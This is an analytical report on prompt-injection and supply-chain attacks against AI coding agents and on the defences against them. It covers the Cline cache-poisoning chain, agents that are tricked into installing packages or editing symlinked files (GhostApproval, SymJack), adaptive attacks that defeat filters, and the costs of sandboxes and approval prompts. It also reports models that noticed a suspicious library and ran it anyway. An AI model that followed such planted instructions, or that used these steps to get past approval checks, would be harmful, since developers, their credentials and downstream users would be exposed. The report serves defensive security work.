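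The attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on GPT-5.5 in Codex. The researchers designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't need to change it for the others. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway. Noticing the mismatch should have been enough to stop a security review, so at least part of the failure was in how the models acted on the evidence.

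A more obvious attack had failed against Claude Code shortly before. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, had added an instruction telling AI agents to delete a project's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. The contrast suggests that Claude Code was better at spotting a hostile order than a plausible recommendation. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injection, neither found it.

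AI Now gives no success rate, and the researchers say only that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success". They modified just one library, though they expect the method to work on others. The result therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's commissioned test of auto mode, in which no attack succeeded. It does show that a determined attacker could find a case that auto mode missed, at least on these models.

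In manual mode, the developer would normally have to approve the script before it ran, which offers some protection. But the script's name and the README's advice make the request look like part of the review, so a developer who isn't a security specialist has little reason to refuse. A folder-trust dialog doesn't prevent the attack, because the README is ordinary documentation and doesn't need the special trust that some configuration files do.

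A sandbox could limit the damage. The researchers did not try to escape from one, but they argue that it isn't complete protection, because an attacker who can already run code inside it can look for a way out. They cite two earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, and Pillar's sandbox escapes also give the argument some support.

AI Now advises organisations with safety-critical systems not to let any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Following this advice strictly would prevent the attack, but it would also rule out much of the work that Anthropic and OpenAI promote their agents for, including checking open-source libraries for flaws. AI Now opposes the rapid adoption of AI for cyber defence, and one demonstration isn't enough to justify its recommendation for every project. The caution is easier to defend for a power plant or a hospital,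 where a compromised machine could endanger people.

Friendly Fire fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but the researchers contacted both vendors and offered to help them reproduce it. They also removed the malicious parts of the program and published the files for other researchers to study.

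## Have attackers used these weaknesses on real projects?

Attackers have almost certainly used these weaknesses at least once. The clearest case is an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, in February 2026, although the evidence that it began with prompt injection is circumstantial. Nearly all the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, who mostly used copies of a project or told the vendor what they had found. Tenet's fake error reports hijacked agents at real companies, but researchers sent those too.

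The evidence for real attacks varies in quality. A company that writes a post-mortem has logs that nobody else can see, but also has a reason to play down the harm. An official advisory is good evidence of which versions an attacker altered, but may contain little about how the attacker got in. Outside researchers can sometimes work that out from public traces, but only by inference.

### Cline: from an issue to the publishing credentials

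Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to 21 December 2025, when the company added a workflow that used Claude Code Action to sort new GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline now calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The job's GitHub token could edit issues but not code. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, notes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the only secret directly at risk was Cline's Anthropic API key. The build cache was a more serious danger. GitHub Actions stores files there, such as downloaded libraries, so later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Any workflow on the main branch can write to this cache, so the job that read strangers' issues shared it with the job that published a test version of Cline every night.

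Khan describes an attack that needs only one issue:

1. The issue's title persuades Claude to install a package. The package runs a script during installation, so Claude has no chance to inspect the code first.
2. The script fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. It can't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones once the cache passes that size.
3. The script saves altered files under the names that the nightly job will look for.
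4. The nightly job restores those files and runs the attacker's code, with Cline's publishing credentials within reach.

A recent change at GitHub had made this much easier. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared an overfull cache only once every 24 hours. It then began clearing it immediately, which let an attacker replace the entries within minutes.

The credentials for Cline's nightly test releases could also publish finished versions. The two extension marketplaces that Cline used tie a credential to the publisher, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and npm package for its nightly and finished releases. Its editor extension had about 5 million installs.

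### An unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026, then sent several emails and a message to Cline's chief executive. Cline didn't act until Khan published the details on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

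The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

The release added an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Everything else matched the previous version, and the editor extensions were unaffected. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* includes the official notice, which confirms the compromised token and the added script.

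*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the compromised Cline release. Nobody has published a count of the users who installed it, but the number was probably lower, since automated builds also download packages and one person may download a package several times. Likhith works for StepSecurity, whose monitoring service flagged the release after 14 minutes. Cline's automated pipeline had published earlier releases with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from a user account and had no such record. The safer publishing method did not protect Cline because npm still accepted the old token.

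Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate and poses no security risk. Likhith considers it dangerous to install without consent, because it has broad access to a machine and can keep running after the user removes Cline. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it probably didn't apply, because it affected versions before 2026.1.29 and the script fetched the latest one. Neither account describes an attacker taking control of an installed copy. The harm was probably small, but only because of what the attacker chose to publish, since the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same machines.

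### Was prompt injection the way in?

Cline confirms that a token was stolen and that the workflow was vulnerable, but says only that an attacker "could" carry out the injection. Khan says the attacker's route is unclear, though the issue-sorting agent is the most obvious candidate. Khan did find that Cline's nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool Khan had released publicly.

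The strongest link to prompt injection comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an investigation that used a tool based on Claude Code. Bargury found in a public archive of GitHub activity that an unknown account had copied Cline's repository on 28 January and opened an issue 12 minutes later. The issue's title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package, in wording close to Khan's own tests.

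This was 12 days before Khan's disclosure, but Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the idea there. In an update reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies having openly tested the attack on Cline's own repository.

Bargury is highly confident in this account, and the wording, the timing and the later cache failures all support it. But the account includes no log of Claude running the command, and Bargury couldn't recover the script that the package would have fetched. Bargury dates the theft to the day of the issue, but the publishing credentials could leak only after a nightly job restored the poisoned files, and the first signs of that came three days later.

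Claude would probably have followed the attacker's instructions. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, which installed the package in every one of Khan's tests, although only 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded in the Gray Swan competition. Khan's wording, which the attacker seems to have copied, made the installation look like routine preparation.

Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug bounty hunter, because the added software was harmless and the same account had targeted a New Relic test repository the day before. That earlier attempt used a command hidden in a branch name and involved no AI. People who search for weak pipelines may see an agent that reads issues filed by strangers as another type of target.

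Larger vendors have had similar weaknesses. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a demonstration that targeted the npm package for Codex. It combined prompt injection in OpenAI's issue-labelling workflow with a sandbox escape and cache poisoning.

### What the AI agent did in other incidents

In several other attacks on developers, an AI agent had a smaller part or none at all.

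| Incident | Main evidence | Way in | Part played by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Solidity extension, 2025 | Security company's investigation | A developer installed it | None |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Vendor's advisory | A GitHub token with too much access | Intended to delete data |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Maintainers' post-mortem | A command hidden in a pull request title | Searched for secrets afterwards |
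| Miasma worm, 2026 | Security company's analysis | Settings that run commands automatically | None needed; the harness ran the command |
| Planted AGENTS.md file, October 2026 | Security company's report | Unknown | Told to install malware, which security software blocked |
| Fake Claude Code extension, October 2026 | Victim's post-mortem | A stolen access key | None, but old agent transcripts contained credentials |

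An attacker added instructions to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding extension, telling the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version but said an error kept the added code from running. The attacker had broken into the project by other means and used the planted instructions only as the payload.

The attack on Nx, a popular build tool, also began without a language model. A workflow pasted pull request titles into a shell command, so an attacker could put a command in a title and have the shell run it. The attacker stole a publishing token and released malicious packages. On machines that had Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line agents, the malware started them with their permission checks turned off and asked them to look for files likely to hold secrets. Malware already on the machine was misusing the agents, so a model better at ignoring instructions planted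 in documents wouldn't necessarily have helped.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes the Miasma worm, another attack that didn't depend on fooling a model. The worm added commands to settings files for seven developer tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Opening a folder or installing a project's libraries could run the malware.

The planted AGENTS.md file is the closest of these cases to prompt injection on a developer's own machine. In *Markdown Is the New Executable* (2026), Forever Security reports finding the file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to change its settings, connect to a server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious npm package. anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Forever's software stopped the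 installation and that npm later removed the package.

Forever's researchers found that a website can put a file in that folder without the user clicking anything, though they didn't know how this file got there. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads if the user has worked there before. When the researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program as instructed in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which changed its settings as instructed in about half of their tests. The tests show that the method works, but the evidence of real use is one file on one customer's machine, reported by a company that sells protection against such attacks.

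The fake Claude Code extension reached many more people and needed no prompt injection. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (2026), the attacker started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI computing supplier, and that Fireworks had exposed. The attacker used it to open a store of old coding-agent transcripts, a few of which contained credentials. With those credentials, the attacker moved through several of Cursor's internal services and found another credential, for the extension marketplace's cache.

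For about 11 hours on 29 October, Cursor's marketplace served an altered copy of Anthropic's extension to at most 5,000 users. The copy tried to give the attacker remote access to each user's machine. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that coding errors and missing administrator rights prevented this on most machines. Cursor's investigation found that the attacker had used Cursor's own systems, although an early post by an outside researcher was titled "Anthropic hacked".

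Download counts can be a poor measure of harm. One developer lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency to the fake Solidity extension, according to Snyk. The Open VSX marketplace had recorded more than 50,000 downloads of the extension, but Snyk knew of no other victims.

### How many projects are exposed?

In a September 2026 search, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action. This count measures how widely people use the action, and it includes files whether or not a stranger can start the agent. Some workflows may respond only to maintainers, require approval before each run, or give the agent no tool that could do much damage. Cline's workflow was dangerous because it combined an open trigger, shell access and a cache shared with the release job, and a search for the action's name detects none of these.

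Fendley and colleagues came closer to measuring vulnerability by finding 4,174 workflow files that an outsider could hijack. The two searches covered different sets of files and agents, so dividing 4,174 by 30,300 would not give the share of Claude workflows at risk.

Aikido's PromptPwnd research, published in December 2025, found at least five Fortune 500 companies with exposed workflows. Aikido, which sells security scanning, did not claim that anyone had attacked these companies. Khan notes that the research described exactly the pattern in Cline's workflow, and Cline added that workflow 17 days after the findings became public.

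Counting files can also understate the danger, since one vulnerable workflow can put everyone who installs the project's software at risk. A public code search misses private repositories, although strangers usually can't open issues in them.

### Why a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence

Some of the most serious published flaws, including the Gemini CLI settings flaw and Plugin4Shell, had no known victims when CISA and Sakis reported on them. Attacks may have gone unnoticed or happened since.

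The Cline case shows how easily a project might miss the theft of a credential. The suspicious issue stayed open for about five minutes before someone closed it and changed its title to "user error". It was later deleted, and Bargury could recover it only because a separate archive had kept a copy. On 11 February, Cline checked its past releases and correctly reported that none was unauthorised. But that check could reveal a stolen credential only if someone had already used it to publish software, and the npm token was still active. If whoever held the token had never released anything, Cline might never have learned of the theft.

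Other stolen secrets can be even harder to trace. A thief can use a GitHub token to read private code without publishing anything, and charges on a stolen model key may look like ordinary use. The owner may have no reason to connect either theft with an issue that an agent read weeks earlier.

The lack of reports is some evidence that attackers don't yet commonly use hijacked agents to release malware. Frequent attacks of this kind would leave many altered packages behind, and services like StepSecurity's look for those. Thefts in which the attacker only copied secrets or code are much harder to rule out.

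## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A project may never learn that its agent leaked a secret, so it matters a lot whether a defence prevents the attack. In tests, restrictions enforced by ordinary software have resisted attacks better than attempts to make a model recognise planted instructions. These restrictions also leave more tasks unfinished, take more time and cost more money.

### Training and filters against an attacker who adapts

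Developers can train a model against injection by showing it many documents that contain planted instructions and rewarding it for sticking to the user's request. A filter is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text and flags anything resembling an attack. Both defences tend to do well against attacks collected in advance.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. In one method, a language model proposed planted texts, software scored how well each one worked, and the model used the best to write the next batch. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

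A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Two other defences rely on the prompt, one by marking off trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against these from as low as 1% to above 95%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

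The attacks that worked often presented the malicious task as a required step before the user's own task. Others read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of harmless text. This problem is probably worse in software projects, where a README may legitimately tell contributors to run a script. *CodeSentinel* (2026) describes a filter designed for code that cleans one passage at a time and doesn't fully handle long-running agents or instructions spread over many files.

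The 90% figure describes what a determined attacker can achieve, not the share of everyday attacks that get through. Nasr and colleagues gave their search method a large computing budget and access to the filters' confidence scores. A stranger opening a pull request normally has neither, though anyone can practise against their own copy of a public product. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

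Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 18 defences and concluded that most stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. Their conclusion agrees with the general finding but is weaker evidence, because they ran no tests of their own. They attribute their table of bypass rates to Nasr and colleagues, but it gives 89% for PIGuard instead of 71% and includes TaskTracker, a detector that was not among the 12 tested.

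Newer models are much better at resisting attacks that are not adapted to them. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with auto mode switched off, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models in the comparison. The results show that training can carry over to unfamiliar attacks, but the test did not measure how these models would fare against an attacker who studied them.

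### Sandboxes, separate keys and permitted tools

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Codex's default sandbox as an isolated container with no access to the host's files or network. The sandbox still has to contain the project, which may include a secret. In GitInject, Codex's sandbox let the agent read the folder where the checkout step had stored the GitHub token.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A developer who has to add another exception every time a build fails may eventually turn the sandbox off.

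Limits on outgoing traffic stop an agent from sending data straight to an attacker's server. They work best for agents that need few connections, such as those that only edit local code. They do much less for agents that post to GitHub, as Comment and Control showed.

Secrets are safer where the agent can't read them. Gemini CLI and Copilot tried this but left the keys where the agent could get them. A stronger design keeps the key in a process outside the sandbox. That process adds the key to approved requests and never shows it to the agent. An attacker could still have the agent make approved requests, so the process should accept only narrow ones, such as posting a comment on the current pull request.

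The remaining option in the harness is to restrict what the agent may do. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested several ways of doing this on a team of four coding agents, in which one coordinated the work, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the repair. They planted instructions in five places, including the README, AGENTS.md and the test output. The instructions asked for plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as writing to a project file.

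| Restriction | Attacks that worked | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list of permitted actions for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| A separate list for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as deleting everything or opening password files, while the attacks used ordinary project operations. A list tailored to the task helped more, but it had to let at least one agent edit the source code, and every agent shared that permission.

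CapScope, the researchers' own system, gives each agent only the permissions its part of the job requires. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call predicts what the task will need from the developer's request and the project's file names. Ordinary code checks that prediction and freezes it as the upper limit on the whole team's permissions. The agent that runs the tests gets no permission to edit code, so planted text in the test output can't make it add a backdoor.

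The models proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs with CapScope, and the harness stopped it in all but three, where the planted text was in AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that an agent can receive broader permissions than it needs, or that planted text can influence how the coordinating agent divides the work.

The results are promising but come from one model and five small Python projects, and the attacks were not adapted to CapScope. Some of the extra time came from agents repeating requests that the harness had refused. CapScope also needs a sandbox, because an agent with permission to run a project's tests can run whatever code those tests load.

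### Keeping strangers' text away from privileged actions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step involves untrusted text, a second model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns a value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may see it, then checks those labels against a security policy before each tool call.

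In the example where the README asks for the team's favourite colour, the program would read the file, have the second model draft a diagram, and save the result. The planted text could spoil the diagram, but it could not add a step that opens the private notes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that untrusted data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program already had steps to open the notes and post a comment, the labels would have to keep the colour out of the comment.

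This security can sharply reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, whose tasks include office work, travel and banking. CaMeL cut attack success from 41.5% to zero, but also cut task completion from 61.9% to 30.9%. Hu and colleagues had reduced the number of times CaMeL could retry a plan, and they put the original result at about 35%. Maloyan and Namiot cite 77% of tasks completed with provable security, so the loss may depend heavily on the planning model.

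CaMeL is harder to use for coding, because a programmer often can't plan the next step before seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans for open-ended work on a computer averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. The plans must also be written in a restricted form of Python that, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), doesn't let the planner define functions.

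Hu and colleagues tested how far a coding agent can be separated from the bug reports it works on and still fix the bugs. They took 232 real bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues, and inserted instructions to write or delete a file. With no defence, GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs but carried out 97% of the attacks. When a separate agent read the reports and could pass no information about them to the privileged agent, no attacks succeeded, but no bugs were fixed either.

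Their own design, Twin Agent, lets the agent that reads the report send the privileged agent hints of up to 100 characters, and a filter checks each one. The length limit relies on the observation that attacks on strong models usually need long texts, while a useful hint can be brief. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and stopped every attack in the original set, at about twice the cost of the undefended agent.

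Hu and colleagues then attacked Twin Agent with hints optimised to persuade the privileged agent. The agent that read the report always passed the hints on, but the attack reached its goal in only 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. None of those 11 attacks worked again in five repeats, so their success seems to depend partly on chance. A larger gap is that the privileged agent can read the whole repository, and Twin Agent treats only the bug report as untrusted, not the code. It would therefore not protect an agent that reviews a stranger's pull request.

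Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler guide for people who can't redesign their agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should run under human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers making changes, so it applies to attacks that delete files or add backdoors as well as to data theft. In Meta's coding example, an agent with access to production systems reads only material from trusted authors.

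A typical agent that reviews strangers' pull requests breaks the rule because it reads their text, holds a token and posts comments. It would comply if it had no access to secrets, but an attacker could still get it to write a misleading review. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it considers less serious. That is reasonable for a travel assistant but less so for a code reviewer, because a misleading review may lead a project to merge a dangerous change.

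### GitInject's countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues measured what a maintainer can achieve by changing only the workflow. They ran nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and five ordinary review tasks to check whether the agent was still useful.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't store the checkout credential | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
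| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Credential, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The first countermeasure is one line in the workflow, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout step from leaving the GitHub token in a settings file. It blocked three attacks and had no downside, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the checkout step, with or without an AI agent. The setting doesn't protect other secrets, such as the key for Google's model.

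Restricting tools blocked the remaining credential theft, because the agent could no longer run the commands the theft required. It also blocked one ordinary task that required those commands. Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, but it also means the agent can't review changes to most documentation. This defence may not last, because Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, which Isbarov and colleagues did not test as a route for attacks.

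Two attacks still worked with all three measures in place. One was the billing attack. The harness sends the long description to the model even if the agent has no tools, so the workflow has to check the description's length first. The other attack used the pull request's description to persuade the reviewer to overlook a flaw.

Tool restrictions can't stop this second attack because the agent takes only permitted actions. It reads the change and posts a review that leaves out one finding. The harness can block a harmful command, but it can't detect that a finding is missing. All four attacks of this type succeeded despite the tool restriction. They also succeeded when the agent could not merge changes, because the maintainer still received a review that didn't mention the flaw.

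The author filter stopped every attack in the test because all of them came from people outside the trusted list, whose changes it refuses to review. It would not stop a malicious instruction file that the project had already merged. Adding the other three measures brought no further gain in this test and caused one more ordinary task to fail, though they would offer some protection if an attacker took over a trusted account.

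### Human approval and approval fatigue

A project can require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's contribution starts a workflow. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never runs and none of the GitInject attacks can work. If the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before, because approval neither cleans the text nor limits what the agent can do. The protection therefore depends on whether the maintainer checks the contribution, including any instruction files and hidden comments.

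Approval prompts for individual actions come so often that people stop reading them. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. But the 97% approval rate in real use also suggests fatigue, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem to exercise judgement when a question is infrequent and concerns the work as a whole. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

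Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the files or web pages the agent has read, so text planted in those sources can't reach it directly. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of simulated attempts to send data out and 17% of real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, none chosen to test prompt injection. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

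Maloyan and Namiot propose reducing the number of approval prompts by matching them to the risk of each action. The agent could read project files silently and edit them if it logged the changes in an activity feed, but it would need approval to run commands or use the network and could never open credentials. This would probably reduce fatigue, but it treats edits inside the project as fairly safe. IDEsaster and Pillar's sandbox escapes showed that such an edit can make another program run an attacker's code. Auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, has the same weakness, because edits inside the project skip the classifier.

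### What maintainers and developers can do now

A maintainer can start by turning off credential storage in the checkout step. The next priority is to prevent any job that reads strangers' text from accessing publishing credentials or a cache shared with the release job. Cline's workflow lacked this separation. For most projects, it also makes sense to require approval before an outsider can start the agent, and to read any changes to instruction or settings files before approving the run.

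Projects that need fully automatic reviews can use GitInject's three-part combination, with a limit on input length and a spending cap on the model key. They should load instruction files only from the main branch if the harness allows it. Even with these defences, a favourable AI review is not good evidence that a stranger's change is safe, so a person should still read changes to code that handles logins, secrets or releases.

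A developer working alone gains most by opening unfamiliar projects in a container or virtual machine that holds no cloud tokens, login keys or browser sessions. Planted text may still take over the agent, but the attacker will have much less to steal. Work that needs real credentials can go in a separate session that reads only trusted material, in line with the Rule of Two.

For everyday work, a developer who approves nearly every prompt is probably safer with auto mode, or with a sandbox and a short list of permitted commands. Letting the agent run any command, or any Python script, without asking removes most of the benefit of manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes important changes to production systems.

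## Why do vendors close reports as known limitations or outside their threat model?

Reviewing each action protects a developer only if the approval prompt describes the action correctly. In July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, an attack in which some coding agents asked permission to edit a harmless-looking file and then changed a sensitive one. The report covers six products. Amazon Web Services, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but did not fix the flaw. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

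User consent is also the most common reason vendors give for closing reports in other disputes over coding agents. It is a good reason only when the approval prompt shows users the facts that matter to their decision. Vendors have also closed reports because the behaviour was intended, they already knew about it, or their threat model didn't cover how the attack began.

### A link disguised as a settings file

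A symbolic link is a file that points to another file. A program that opens the link normally opens the target, and attackers have exploited this since the early days of Unix. Wiz put a link called `project_settings.json` in a repository and pointed it at the file that lists which keys the developer's machine accepts for remote login. The README contained an instruction to add a line to the settings file. If a developer told the agent to set up the project, the agent added the attacker's key to the list, and the attacker could then log in without a password.

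The harness lets the agent write outside the project because it checks the link's location, not its target. Some products made this worse by showing the user only the link's name. In Claude Code, the model's visible reasoning showed that the file was really a shell configuration file, but the approval prompt named only `project_settings.json` as the file to edit.

| Product | What the user saw | First response | Outcome |
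|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | An Undo button after the write | Accepted | Fixed in May 2026, with CVE-2026-12958 |
| Antigravity (Google) | A prompt with the link's name | Accepted | Fixed in May 2026; CVE under consideration in July |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Accepted | Fixed in 3.0, with CVE-2026-50549 |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged | No fix |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged after nearly four months | No fix by July 2026 |
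| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A prompt with the link's name | Outside the threat model; closed as Informative | Later versions warn about links |

Augment has since taken a firmer position. A spokesperson told SC Media that the company had reproduced the findings but considered them expected behaviour and would not issue a patch, according to clinesec's *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*. This is hard to defend, because Augment's agent never asked the user anything. It also followed a link to a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and displayed the file's contents in the chat.

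When Wiz published, only three of the six vendors had treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, although Wiz argues that most did.

### Anthropic's argument and the date of its warning

Anthropic replied a day after Wiz's report. It pointed out that users must confirm they trust a folder before a session starts, and that the user in this attack had also approved the edit. It therefore said that a malicious link in a trusted folder "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model".

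Wiz calls this position coherent, and there is a good case for it. A developer who trusts a hostile repository can be harmed in many ordinary ways, such as by running its tests, and no prompt about file edits will prevent that. The vendor has to leave some decisions to the user.

The counterargument to Anthropic is that consent requires accurate information. A user who agrees to change a project's settings has not agreed to let a stranger log in. Anthropic's two points also conflict. If trusting the folder authorized every edit, Claude Code wouldn't need to ask about individual ones. It asks because some edits need a separate decision, and the user can't make that decision without knowing which file will change.

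On 7 July, Anthropic added a different explanation. It told Wiz that Claude Code had warned about links in its edit prompts since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Anthropic described the warning as hardening that followed an internal review.

That seems to conflict with Wiz's own table, which lists Claude Code version 2.1.42. This version is later than 2.1.32, so it should have included the warning. Perhaps the warning didn't appear for the kind of file Wiz used, or Wiz took its screenshots on an older version than it listed. Running the same test on both versions would settle the question. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards find the link's real target and warn before writing to sensitive files.

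The timing also makes the February reply look odd. If the current version already displayed a warning, the simplest response would have been to ask Wiz to retest. Instead, Anthropic argued that the situation was the user's responsibility. The security consultant behind clinesec suggests that Anthropic's engineers had added the warning before the people answering reports knew about it, which seems the most likely explanation.

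### What did the user agree to?

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes a similar trick with a copied file. In an instruction file in the repository, the attacker tells the agent to copy some videos into a documentation folder. The supposed videos contain settings, and the files they replace are links to the agent's configuration, so the copy overwrites it. The agent uses the shell's copy command, which avoids the checks on its built-in editing tools. The user approves what looks like routine housekeeping, and the attacker's program runs the next time the agent starts.

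Adversa made this work on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, Codex and xAI's Grok Build. Google declined the report because the victim had cloned the repository and approved the command, which Google counted as a user attacking themselves. OpenAI's bounty programme called the attack theoretical and also pointed to the user's approval. Anthropic cited a rule that excludes links used to get around permission prompts, and again held users responsible for folders they trust. Cursor called the report a duplicate. xAI and GitHub had not replied when Adversa updated its account in late May.

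SecurityWeek partly agreed with the vendors. It wrote that SymJack "is not a bug within the coding agents" because a user could refuse the copy, but acknowledged that nothing the user sees looks concerning.

User approval is a strong defence for a vendor when the approval prompt shows the real effect of the action. If an agent asks to delete a named folder and the user agrees, the user is responsible for the loss. In SymJack, the prompt accurately shows the copy command but doesn't show where the data will end up. The harness can check this before asking, while a developer would have to inspect every link by hand, so the vendor is much better placed to prevent the mistake.

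The argument that the user gave approval is even weaker when a build pipeline automatically approves every tool call. Adversa notes that the same attack then needs no clicks. A vendor can reply that the maintainer chose automatic approval, but the maintainer chose it for convenience, before anyone had seen the malicious pull request.

Folder trust raises a similar problem because the dialogs give users different information. Adversa AI compared four of them. Those in Claude Code and Copilot CLI had a general question about trusting the folder. Cursor's agent had a warning that the project might start MCP servers, and Gemini CLI listed those servers by name. Trusting the folder was the default in all four. Datadog Security Labs found that, once a user trusts a repository, Codex and Claude Code can run code from it before the user types a prompt. Users who answered a general question may have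 thought they were letting the agent read and edit files, whereas those who had just read a list of programs agreed to something fairly specific.

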